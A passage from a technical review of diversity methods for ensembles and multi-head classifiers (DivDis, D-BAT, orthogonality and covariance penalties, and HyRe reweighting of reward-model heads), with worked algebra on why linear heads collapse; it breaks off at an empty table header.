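| Test style | Best of 64 ordinary heads | Best of 64 with the gradient penalty |
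|---|---|---|
| Art | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Cartoon | 78.7% | 81.1% |
| Photograph | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Sketch | 71.7% | 72.8% |

Picking the best of 64 heads by test accuracy partly rewards luck, so Teney and colleagues took the heads that did best on art and tested them on images of horses and people from another collection. The area under the curve, where 50 is chance, rose from 74.6 to 79.7, and no other penalty scored above 76.3. Here rewarding differences between heads did seem to produce a head that the other penalties missed, although the improvement on PACS itself was small.

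In 2022, Teney and colleagues found much larger effects on a frozen backbone when they added the penalty that keeps gradients close to natural variation in the data. They passed collages through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary heads on its features still used only the digit and averaged 62.6% over the four test sets. With both penalties, the best heads averaged 85.8% in one configuration, against a ceiling of 95.1%. Eight separate networks trained on raw pixels with the same two penalties averaged 76.2%, against a ceiling of 85.5%.

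Heads on frozen, pretrained features can find several very different rules. But the comparison with raw pixels doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because it also changes the pretraining and the architecture. The higher ceiling shows that the pretrained features made every picture easier to classify. The task also suits frozen features unusually well. Teney and colleagues took the features from a middle layer that keeps an 8 × 8 map of the image, so the four pictures occupied different parts of the feature vector, whereas a bird and the water behind it do not separate as neatly.

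In the same paper, Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. Ten networks that differed only in their seeds scored between 60.2% and 78.5%. They froze one that scored 68.4% and trained 12 linear heads on it with their two constraints. The best head scored 81.6%, higher than any of the ten networks, though the outcome depended heavily on which network supplied the features. As in the DivDis comparison on Waterbirds, only the heads were trained with a diversity objective.

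### Separate networks trained one after another

D-BAT trains separate networks with a diversity objective based on their predictions. When Pagliardini and colleagues train more than two networks, they average each new network's disagreement penalty over all the earlier ones.

In the controlled D-BAT experiments, small convolutional networks with no shared backbone and no pretraining learned from images with two completely correlated features. The target data were unlabelled images from the test distribution. When colour fully predicted a digit's label in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% for an ordinary network to 90.2% for the better of two D-BAT networks. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 94.8% on digits paired with garments, and from 50.0% to 73.3% on digits paired with vehicles.

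The target data mattered more on some tasks than on others. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the target images with other CIFAR-10 categories, such as frogs and cats, the last figure fell to 58.0%. The corresponding change for garments lowered the result by only about six points.

Pagliardini and colleagues also trained pairs of larger networks, ResNet-50s or ResNet-18s, on more natural data. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% on Camelyon17 and from 86.0% to 88.7% on Waterbirds. On Office-Home, a collection of household objects, it rose by less than a point, which was within the variation between runs. They do not state whether these networks started from pretrained weights.

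Two of these results allow a rough comparison with DivDis. On digits paired with vehicles, DivDis scored a little over 75% and D-BAT 73.3%. On Camelyon17, where both used unlabelled images from the validation hospital, DivDis scored 90.4% and D-BAT 88.8%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The losses differ, and the architectures probably do too, so sharing a backbone could have a real effect that these scores don't show. Still, they give no sign that separate networks have difficulty learning a second rule when the loss encourages it. This makes it more likely that most of DivDis's lead on Waterbirds comes from the objective and the target data rather than the shared backbone.

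The Waterbirds figures from the two papers are not comparable. Lee and colleagues report worst-group accuracy after training on data in which background and bird type are completely correlated, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues report overall accuracy when the background matches the bird 95% of the time. The two teams also used different versions of the images, as Benoit and colleagues point out.

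Separate networks take more compute to train than heads on a shared backbone. DivDis needs the compute of about two ordinary training runs for any small number of heads, because it also processes batches of target data. D-BAT needs one run for the first network and about two for each later one, or roughly three for a pair and nine for five networks. It must also compute the earlier networks' predictions on the target data, and it has to train the networks one after another. Tuning and training on their three natural datasets took Pagliardini and colleagues about two weeks on a single graphics processor. The tuning included a search for the weight of the disagreement penalty, whose best value ranged from one millionth to 1 across their experiments.

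Sharing a trainable backbone also affects the order of training. The heads more or less have to learn together, because changing the backbone for a later head would alter the outputs of earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues prefer sequential training, partly because simultaneous training can lose the simplest rule, which is sometimes the right one. In the 2021 collage experiments by Teney and colleagues, however, only simultaneous training produced models that used the other pictures. When models were trained in sequence, each new one used another pixel of the same digit. The better order seems to depend on the objective, so a comparison of shared and separate networks should also keep the order the same.

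### Comparisons that change only one thing

| Comparison | Backbone | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis or two ordinary networks, Waterbirds | Trained; pretraining not stated | Sharing, objective, target data | 82.4% or 36.0% in the worst group |
| Gradient penalty on shared or separate networks, collages | Trained from scratch | Sharing | One picture learned or all four |
| 32 separate networks with or without the gradient penalty, collages | Trained from scratch | Objective | Average of 76.9% or 62.7% |
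| 64 heads with or without the gradient penalty, activities | Pretrained and frozen | Objective | Best head 67.1% or 64.9% |
| 64 heads with or without the gradient penalty, PACS | Fine-tuned, then frozen | Objective | Best head 84.2% or 82.9% |
| D-BAT or an ordinary network, digits with vehicles | Trained from scratch | Objective, target data | 73.3% or 50.0% |
| DivDis or D-BAT, Camelyon17 | Trained; pretraining not stated | Sharing, objective, probably architecture | 90.4% or 88.8% |

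Only the second row isolates sharing, and it does so with an objective that a shared backbone can easily defeat. No row isolates pretraining.

Work on ordinary ensembles offers cleaner tests of sharing, although it measures something else. *Anytime Inference with Distilled Hierarchical Neural Ensembles* (2020) compares 16 image classifiers in three arrangements, all with the same loss. When the classifiers shared the first three of five blocks of layers and then split all at once, their scores varied significantly less between members than those of independent networks. When they branched gradually, like a tree, the variation was about the same as for independent networks. The point at which members separate may therefore matter more than whether they share any layers, which would put heads that separate only at the last layer at a disadvantage.

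*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that predicts a robot's movements. Five independent networks, or five heads on a shared trunk, each predict the same movements, and the spread of their predictions is used to estimate the error. At 100 steps, the longest horizon compared, the error was about twice as large relative to the spread for the heads as for the independent networks. The heads were overconfident because their predictions were too similar. Part of the difference may come from the independent networks' smaller errors, since averaging five of them removes more noise.

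Both results suggest that sharing makes members more alike when nothing in the loss encourages them to differ. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives the same reason for adding a fixed random network to its shared-base ensemble. But varied scores are weak evidence that members follow different rules. Thirty-two collage networks with different seeds all relied on the digit, even though their scores varied.

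Researchers have long varied how much ensemble members share. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) introduced TreeNets, whose members share their early layers up to a chosen depth, and studied the range from a single network to fully independent ones. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) comes closer to the design needed to answer this question. It applies diversity objectives to independent networks, TreeNets, and a design with even fewer parameters, in which members differ from a common network only by a rank-one change to each weight matrix. However, its objectives compare predictions on training images or random inputs, not on target data chosen to make two rules disagree.

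A direct test could use the DivDis loss to train three pairs of classifiers on Waterbirds with complete correlation: two separate networks, two heads on a shared trainable backbone, and two heads on a frozen one. All three pairs would have the same pretrained starting weights, target images and tuning budget. Comparing the separate networks with the shared trainable backbone would measure the effect of sharing, and comparing the two backbones would measure the effect of freezing. Repeating all three without the diversity term would show how much of the gain depends on it, and starting the first two pairs from random weights would show the effect of pretraining.

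The test should count how often, over many seeds, at least one member learns to recognise the bird, because average accuracy can hide that a method succeeds completely in half its runs and fails in the rest. The test would not need a new algorithm, since the DivDis loss uses only the members' predictions and therefore works unchanged on two networks that share no weights.

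## Why do heads on the same features become copies, and what keeps them apart?

Without a diversity objective, two linear heads trained on a frozen backbone usually give almost the same answers, even if they start from different random weights. Researchers call this *collapse*. The heads share their features, labels and loss, and for linear heads this is enough to cause collapse because of the shape of the loss.

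### One best head

The usual loss for a linear head with two possible answers is

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum is the logistic loss, which falls as the training scores move further to the correct side. The last term is *weight decay*, a penalty of strength λ on large weights.

This loss is strictly convex, so the head halfway between two different heads always has a lower loss than the average of their losses. If two heads tied for the lowest loss, the head halfway between them would have an even lower one, so only one head can be the best. Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it from any starting point. Each step over the full training set multiplies the distance between two heads by at most 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size.

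In the worked example with features (3g, b), the best head is a multiple of (3, 1), as is the least-norm head, so it follows the background when background and shape conflict. All the heads therefore learn the same rule, which is wrong in this example.

If two heads train together on a convex loss that stays the same when they are swapped, the loss can never require them to differ. The midpoint between the original pair and the swapped pair is at least as good as either, and at that midpoint the two heads are identical. Diversity objectives such as those of DivDis and D-BAT work by making the total loss non-convex, and the result can then depend on the starting weights. The alternative is to treat the heads differently, for example by training them in sequence or on different data.

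### What survives of the random start

Without weight decay, a plain gradient step adds multiples of the training feature vectors to the head, so it moves the head only within their span. The part of the random start outside that span never changes, and it can alter the scores of new inputs whose features lie partly outside the span.

In the worked example, we can write any head as

w = s(3, 1) + t(−1, 3).

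Training changes only s. The head scores 10s on the training input (3, 1) and −8s + 6t on the conflict input (−3, 1), so it follows the shape there only if t is greater than 4s/3. Suppose the starting weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Among heads with a training score of 1, about a third follow the shape. At a training score of 5, fewer than 2% do, and at 10 only about one in 80,000. The logistic loss always falls as the training score rises, so s keeps growing and the random starting value of t matters less and less. Heads without weight decay therefore also end up pointing the same way, but much more slowly.

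This example also makes random starts look more useful than they are, because the one direction that training doesn't change happens to separate the shape from the background. With 2,048 features and 200 training photographs, training leaves at least 1,848 dimensions unchanged. A random vector in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any particular direction, including the one that distinguishes animals from ground. Whatever a new photograph shows, the heads will disagree on it if its features lie far outside the span of the training features. This disagreement is noise. It can indicate that an input is unfamiliar, which is why some ensembles add fixed random networks, but it is not a search for other rules.

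In practice, heads keep more of their random starting weights than this account suggests, because training stops early. With a step size of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay alone takes about 100,000 steps to shrink the starting weights to 37% of their size. Even inside the span, gradient steps change a head slowly in directions where the training features vary little. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so they can also move a head outside the span.

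### Why random heads can still help

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) seems at first to contradict the convexity argument. It compared three ways of getting variety from one pretrained model: varying the head's starting weights, the order of the training data, or the random subset of the data that each model saw. Only random starting weights reliably produced the kind of variety needed.

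They wanted to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels. For many kinds of shift, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, in a regular way:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The *agreement* of two models, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, sometimes follows a line with the same a and b. Since agreement needs no labels, anyone can then measure a and b on unlabelled data and use them to predict shifted accuracy. This works only if the models agree less on shifted data than on familiar data, by the right amount.

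The table gives the average percentage error of the resulting estimates. The first column is for linear heads on frozen CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. The others are for language models that Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned in full.

| What varied | Corrupted photographs (CLIP) | Questions on Amazon reviews (GPT-2) | Questions on Reddit posts (GPT-2) | Sentence pairs (OPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
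| Starting weights of the head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data (10%) | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

One exception is linear heads on frozen GPT-2, where different subsets gave slightly better estimates on the sentence pairs (5.3% error) than different starting weights (5.9%). Another is language models that generated their answers and so had no new head, where all three sources of variety worked. All three also worked for image networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data.

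The convexity argument describes where training ends, but Saxena and colleagues deliberately stopped their CLIP heads at different points along the way. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size η as low as 0.0005, and their settings for these heads list no weight decay. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies a head's distance from the optimum by about 1 − ηh. With η at 0.0005 and h at 0.01, a head keeps about 98% of its starting distance after 4,900 steps (roughly 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images at their batch size), so heads with different starts will still differ.

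This probably also explains why the other two sources of variety did worse. Heads that start from the same weights and see the data in different orders still share the part of those weights that training has not yet changed, so they agree too much on shifted data. The pattern held for step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.01. Random heads also worked with only ten labelled images per class, where many directions lie outside the span of the training features.

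Random heads were useful here because they disagreed by the right amount, but the straight line for accuracy suggests that they followed similar rules. If one head recognised animals and another recognised the ground, they could be equally accurate on familiar photographs but differ widely on cows in the desert, and then they could not both lie on the line. Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line on Camelyon17, where networks that differ only in their seeds vary widely in accuracy at a new hospital.

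### Orthogonal weights

One way to keep heads apart is to penalise similar weights. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained 32 linear heads on several frozen backbones, with and without the penalty

Ω(W) = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ (ŵᵢ·ŵⱼ)²,

where K is the number of heads, ŵᵢ is the weight vector of head i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different heads. The penalty is zero when all the weight vectors are at right angles. Gillis and colleagues measured weight diversity as one minus the average absolute cosine between the heads' weight vectors. They also used the heads' disagreement to pick out inputs very unlike the training data, and scored this by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

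| Frozen backbone | Weight diversity, ordinary heads | Weight diversity, orthogonal heads | Detection, ordinary heads | Detection, orthogonal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.037 | 0.981 | 0.697 | 0.685 |
| WideResNet-10-4 | 0.038 | 0.970 | 0.845 | 0.869 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.273 | 0.991 | 0.858 | 0.892 |
| DistilBERT (text) | 0.212 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.881 |

The ordinary heads clearly collapsed. On the small convolutional network, each head has 1,280 weights (256 features times five classes), and random vectors of that length have a weight diversity of about 0.98. Training reduced this to 0.037, so the heads finished almost parallel. Convexity explains this result. Gillis and colleagues attribute collapse to the gradient that all heads share through the backbone, but that can't be the reason here because the frozen backbone received no gradient.

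The penalty restored nearly all the weight diversity and did not reduce accuracy on DistilBERT, but it had much less effect on detection. On the small network, detection of very different images got slightly worse. As with orthogonal input gradients, orthogonal heads can still make the same predictions if they differ only in directions in which the features do not vary. Suppose the worked example had a third feature that is zero on every image of interest, so the features are (3g, b, 0). The heads (0.3, 0.1, 0.316) and (0.3, 0.1, −0.316) are orthogonal, apart from rounding, but they give the same score as each other on every such image.

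Predictions on the small network confirm this. Gillis and colleagues measured how much the heads' probabilities varied around their mean,

V(x) = 1/(KC) · Σ [ pₖ(c | x) − p̄(c | x) ]²,

where C is the number of classes, pₖ(c | x) is the probability that head k gives to class c, and p̄ is the average over heads. On familiar images, ten orthogonal heads had an average variance of only 0.00005, whereas ten independent networks had 0.022.

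### Decorrelated activations

To change the predictions more directly, Gillis and colleagues gave each head an extra layer that computes its own short vector zₖ from the shared features, followed by its own classifier. They joined the vectors of all the heads, centred them, stacked them for N inputs into a matrix Z, and added half of the penalty

Ω(Z) = 1/(KD) · ‖ (1/N) ZᵀZ − I ‖²

to the loss. Here D is the length of each zₖ, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is large when activations in different heads rise and fall together. It cannot usually be zero, since heads that all predict the same labels must share some information, so it competes with accuracy.

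On a frozen network for handwritten digits, penalising the weights of the extra layer left the diversity of the heads' activations at 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the classifier above the layer could undo the penalty's effect. The covariance penalty raised diversity to 0.520 and increased the variance of the predictions about sixfold. Detection of digits from classes not seen in training improved from 0.888 to 0.944, and accuracy stayed at 99.8%.

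Making the heads' predictions more varied sometimes made them worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On the small convolutional network, the penalty raised the variance from 0.00005 to 0.009, more than a third of the way to that of independent networks, and made the probabilities more accurate. But detection of very different images fell from 0.679 to 0.605. On the stronger ResNet-18, the penalty raised detection from 0.892 to 0.912, but a penalty eight times stronger reduced it to 0.833, even though the heads became more varied. On DistilBERT, the penalty made detection of related but unfamiliar topics slightly worse. Gillis and colleagues conclude that diversity helps detection only when the features are good.

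None of these experiments tested whether a head had learned a different rule. Their training data did not pair an intended feature with a spurious one, and any disagreement that is more common on unfamiliar inputs improves detection.

### Disagreement on blurred images

Objectives that reward different answers need inputs on which the heads may disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* creates them by blurring training images. The backbone is a *spiking network*, whose units communicate by short pulses, and it stays frozen while five small heads train on satellite images of land. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels of the clear images, and the blurred ones contribute only to the second term of

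L = cross-entropy − 0.3 · D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each head's prediction and the mean prediction of all five. It is zero if all five predictions are identical.

A test with five independently trained networks led to the choice of blur. A measure of their disagreement rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.288 under strong blur, which still leaves the main colours and layout visible. Rotating the images by 90 degrees left the networks nearly as confident as before.

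Heads trained with the objective consistently detected unfamiliar images better than heads trained in the ordinary way. Three backbones with five heads each matched or beat five complete networks on two test collections, with about 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer backbone passes. However, the three backbones were trained independently, so some of the variety came from the backbones.

Blur also makes the loophole in D-BAT easy to exploit, since a head with a hidden layer can learn to recognise blurred images and change its answers only on them. This may not matter for detection, but a designer who wants a head that recognises cows rather than grass needs the heads to disagree on images that show one without the other.

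### Disagreement on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of these ideas in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They froze most of DeiT-3, an image model pretrained on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet, and trained separate copies of its last two layers on the 1.28 million images of the standard version. They trained the copies to make different predictions on training images that were hard for the ensemble, and used no target data.

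For a pair of members, the penalty on an image extends D-BAT's to many classes:

A(x) = −log [ p₁(ŷ) · (1 − p₂(ŷ)) + p₂(ŷ) · (1 − p₁(ŷ)) ],

where ŷ is the class that the first member predicts. The method multiplies this by the weight

αₙ = ℓₙ / ℓ̄²,

where ℓₙ is the loss of the combined ensemble on image n and ℓ̄ is the average loss over the current batch. Hard images get larger weights, and all the weights grow as the ensemble improves. For example, an image with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. This delays most of the disagreement until the ensemble's errors are a better guide to which images are hard.

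Comparing every pair of members is slow, so the method compares one random pair for each batch. With five members, a pass through the data took 53 seconds with one pair per batch and 585 seconds with every pair. Sampling one pair also made it possible to train an ensemble of 50 on the available hardware.

Rubinstein and colleagues counted the distinct answers that five members gave to each ordinary validation image. The average was 1.05 for independently trained members, so they nearly always agreed. With the new method it was 1.36 or 5.00, depending on the tuning.

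An average of 5.00 distinct answers means that all five members answered differently on practically every image. At most one answer can be right, so the members must be wrong at least 80% of the time on average. The combined ensemble was right on only 1.0% of the validation images. Because the members do not fit the familiar data, they are not alternative hypotheses in the sense that matters for underspecified data. The ensemble still detected corrupted images well, because its members' predictions were even more spread out on those images, but nobody could choose a useful classifier from it. The version that averaged 1.36 distinct answers is more promising, with an accuracy of 82.9%.

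A more lightly diversified ensemble gave the best results on shifted images and kept almost all of its accuracy on ordinary images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that image networks misclassify, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

| Images | Single model | Five independent members, combined | Five diversified members, combined | Best of five diversified members |
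|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation images | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 37.9% | 39.9% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 44.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 45.3% |
| Lightly corrupted | 75.6% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Heavily corrupted | 38.5% | 38.6% | 40.7% | 40.4% |

With 50 members, the combined ensemble reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 38.8% and 45.8% for independent members. It lost about two points on ordinary images.

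Most of the gain on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R came from combining members. The best diversified member was hardly better than a single model on either set. On all four shifted sets, it was slightly worse than the best member of an ensemble whose members used different training settings. This is a poor result for picking out one head with the intended rule, though it is useful for building a more accurate ensemble.

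The random pairing may also explain much of the gain. When the method compared all five members on every batch, combined accuracy fell to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, about the same as a single model. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that random pairing sometimes produces diversity even without the penalty.

They also tried training only the last layer of DeiT-3, which amounts to training linear heads on a frozen backbone. Accuracy on shifted images barely changed, but the ensemble was worse at detecting images from unfamiliar categories. The area under the curve fell from 0.977 to 0.964 on one collection and from 0.941 to 0.928 on another. They suggest that a single linear layer makes the problem convex, which makes it harder for the penalty to keep members apart. The ordinary loss is convex in this case, but the penalty is not. The small differences suggest that the penalty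 can work nearly as well on linear heads. With a frozen ResNet-18, however, diversified linear heads were no more accurate than independent ones, and both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R.

Some disagreements are about labels rather than rules. One of the images that divided the members most was a drawing of a cowboy hat, which some called a comic book. Both answers are reasonable, and a member could give either while relying on the same features as the others.

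### Looking for different rules

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works more directly on the features by learning several directions in the frozen feature space. Each direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones and as predictive of the training labels as possible. The method then fits a small linear classifier, or probe, to the features projected onto these directions, using a few labelled examples from the target data. Because the probe combines the directions, none of them has to be a good classifier on its own.

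The worked example shows why this difference matters. If the first direction is the background, (1, 0), the second is the shape, (0, 1), which also predicts every training label. But ordinary training would more likely find (3, 1) first. The only direction left is then (1, −3), which gives both training inputs a score of zero and makes a useless head. It is still a useful ingredient, because

(0, 1) = [ (3, 1) − 3 · (1, −3) ] / 10,

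so a probe that combines the two directions can recover the shape rule. It needs labelled conflict inputs to learn the right combination, since the training labels contain no information about it. With only two features, the method is also bound to keep the missing direction. With thousands, the training labels offer no reason to choose that direction over the many others that score zero on all the training inputs.

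Waterbirds is a better test than ImageNet of whether diversity finds different rules, because its groups separate the bird from the background. Rubinstein and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on the ordinary version of the dataset. The best member's worst-group accuracy was 76.5% with ordinary training, 78.3% with D-BAT, about 83% with their own method, which encourages disagreement on hard training images, and 87.2% with DivDis. DivDis and D-BAT used the validation images as target data, whereas their method used only the training set.

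On this dataset, unlike on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, a diversity objective produced a noticeably better individual member without target data. This was probably possible because the background conflicts with the bird in 240 of the training images, and exactly those images are hard for a network that relies on the background. Without them, the remaining hard images might be blurred or badly cropped, and disagreement about those would not separate the bird from the background.

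## Can many heads on a language model capture different readings of human preferences?

In Waterbirds, the one right rule is to look at the bird. When a language model learns which answers people like, different rules may be right for different people. A set of heads could in principle keep several rules available until someone shows which one they want.

### What comparisons leave open

A *reward model* is a network that scores an answer according to how much people would like it. Developers use the scores to train language models. The reward model itself usually learns from comparisons, in which someone reads two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x and picks one. The standard model of this choice, named after Bradley and Terry, is

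P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ],

where r is the score. If a linear head computes the score from the backbone's features, r = w·φ(x, y), the probability depends only on w·z, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The earlier algebra therefore carries over, with these difference vectors in place of the feature vectors.

Preference data can be underspecified in the same way as the photographs of cows. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every comparison, a head that rewards length fits as well as a head that rewards accuracy. Preference data can also be contradictory, because people want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A head that gives the short answer a probability of 0.6 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.67. A head that gives the detailed answer a probability of 0.6 has a loss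 of 0.75. Ordinary training therefore moves every head towards the same compromise, weighted towards the majority, instead of assigning one head to each group.

Reward models trained on the same data differ in practice. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares ten of them on four parts of RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each part. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant offset. But doubling all of one model's scores would change its gaps without changing which answers it picks, so these variances do not measure how often the models would pick different answers.

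Most benchmarks also can't measure whether a reward model fits a particular person. *RMGAP* (2026) points out that they assume everyone prefers the same answers, and offers 1,097 test cases in which the better answer depends on what the user asked for.

### A hundred heads with fixed random parts

*Hypothesis Reweighting*, or HyRe, trains many heads on pooled preferences and decides how much to trust each one later. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, a revision of work they first posted in December 2024, put 100 heads on reward models built from Gemma, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The score from head k is

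rₖ = gₖ(φ) + v · pₖ(φ),

where φ is the backbone's final feature vector. Training adjusts gₖ, but pₖ is a *prior network*, which starts with random weights and keeps them. The number v, set to 100 in these experiments, controls how large the random part is. The total loss is just the sum of the heads' ordinary losses, with no diversity objective.

Each gₖ has to learn the preferences and also cancel its own random function. It can do this near the training comparisons, but elsewhere the cancellation may fail, and the heads then disagree. Lee, Williams and colleagues preferred this method to an explicit diversity objective because such objectives often produced diverse but inaccurate members in their early experiments, for which they give no figures.

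Prior networks come from research on measuring uncertainty. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the *epinet*, a small network that takes a larger network's features and a random vector, the *index*, as input and adds a correction to the larger network's output. Each index gives a different prediction, so one epinet can replace any number of heads. Only the epinet has to run again for each new index, which takes far less computation than running several complete networks. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) writes the correction as the sum of a learnable part and a fixed prior network, as in HyRe. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) used an epinet to choose which examples people should label, and the language model matched its baseline with fewer labels.

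For linear heads, a prior network may add nothing to a random start. If gₖ has weights w and the prior has weights p, the head's total weights are u = w + p, and a gradient step changes u exactly as if training had started there without a prior. Weight decay makes a difference, because it now applies only to w:

L(u) + (λ/2)‖u − p‖².

Each head therefore has its own best solution. That solution keeps the prior's weight in any direction the training data do not constrain, whereas ordinary weight decay would shrink it to zero. In the worked example, at a training score of 5, making the random weights a hundred times as large would raise the share of heads that follow the shape on the conflict input from under 2% to almost half. Almost half of the heads would instead contradict the shape more strongly than before.

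HyRe used no weight decay, but its heads are not linear. Each network has a hidden layer of 128 units, and the trained part has to approximate a random nonlinear function to cancel it.

The parameter count reveals something else about these heads. Lee, Williams and colleagues report 550,000 extra parameters, or 0.03% of the backbone. Gemma-2B has 2,048 features, so one network with 128 hidden units and 100 outputs needs

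2,048 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 100 + 100 = 275,172

parameters, and two such networks need 550,344. A hundred separate networks of this size would need about 26 million for the trained part alone. The 100 heads must therefore share one trained hidden layer and one random hidden layer, and differ only in how they weight the 256 units.

The backbone was apparently not frozen, since the appendix describes training as end to end and lists only the prior networks as fixed. The 0.03% therefore refers to the parameters that HyRe adds, not the ones that training changes. Training used 5,000 batches of 16 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After training, the heads increase time and memory by less than 1%.

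### Weights from a few labelled examples

To adapt the heads to a new user, HyRe needs a few comparisons labelled by that user. If head k gets Eₖ of them wrong, its weight is

wₖ = exp(−Eₖ) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ),

and the new reward model is the weighted average of the heads. No head changes.

Suppose three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors on five labelled comparisons. If each head's weight is proportional to exp(−errors), the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. On a new comparison, the first head scores answer A higher by 1 point, while the other two score answer B higher by 1 and 2 points. A plain average puts B ahead by 0.67, but the weighted average puts A ahead by about 0.38. With ten labelled comparisons and the same error rates, the weights would be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002.

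Counting errors works better than adding up the logistic loss, because one confident mistake can make that loss very large. On one RewardBench dataset of questions a model should not answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts, but only to 62.3% with the logistic loss.

Averaging also has an advantage over choosing one head. The DivDis paper by Lee and colleagues gives a number of labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

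m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With 100 heads, a difference of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,660 labels. HyRe uses ten or twenty, which cannot reliably identify one head but can reduce the influence of many bad ones. In a test on part of RewardBench with 20 examples, the usual weights gave 93.7% accuracy, and much sharper weights that nearly always selected a single head gave 92.9%.

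### What reweighting gained

RewardBench contains 27 datasets covering chat, safety, reasoning and other tasks. HyRe received labelled examples from each one and computed separate weights for it.

| | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Uniform average of 100 heads | 84.5% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example per dataset | 85.3% | 86.5% | 94.3% |
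| HyRe, 5 examples | 86.4% | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 examples | 87.2% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best single head in hindsight | 88.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Best weights in hindsight | 90.0% | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gain is small and comes from the weighting, since the uniform average never beats the original model. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, one example lowered accuracy and five brought it back to about where it started. The two hindsight rows used the test answers, so they overstate what anyone could achieve, especially when 100 weights are fitted to a small dataset. The 8B model also had little room for improvement. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the top reward models reach 94% on RewardBench but only 84% on its harder successor.

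The comparison is uneven because the original model saw no labels from the test datasets. A few labels may help because they identify the dataset. RewardBench has one set of prompts that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, and a handful of examples is enough to tell them apart. In a related test, weights fitted only to prompts that the model should answer scored 72.6% on a mathematics dataset. When one in ten of the adaptation examples came from that dataset, accuracy rose to 98.9%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that some simple property separates the preferred answers in the mathematics data.

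Other tests come closer to personal preferences. One asks for explanations suited to five levels of education, and another uses ten invented people with detailed biographies. These people, one of whom is a one-year-old boy, are an imperfect substitute for real users. Lee, Williams and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 datasets, including RewardBench.

HyRe compared well with full fine-tuning when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Fine-tuning a reward model on comparisons about helpfulness raised its accuracy on helpfulness more than HyRe did, but significantly lowered its accuracy on harmlessness, and the reverse happened with comparisons about harmlessness. HyRe improved accuracy on whichever goal it was adapted to and kept or slightly improved accuracy on the other. One would expect this from a method that can only mix existing heads, all trained on the same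 general data.

Using fewer than 100 heads still gives most of the benefit. In the 20-example test, accuracy was 90.9% with 5 heads, 93.0% with 25, 93.4% with 50 and 93.7% with 100.

### Where reweighting gained nothing

Lee, Williams and colleagues also tested HyRe on WILDS, a collection of tasks in which the test data come from new places, groups or people. On four of these tasks, reweighting did no better than a uniform average.

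| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | Uniform average | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
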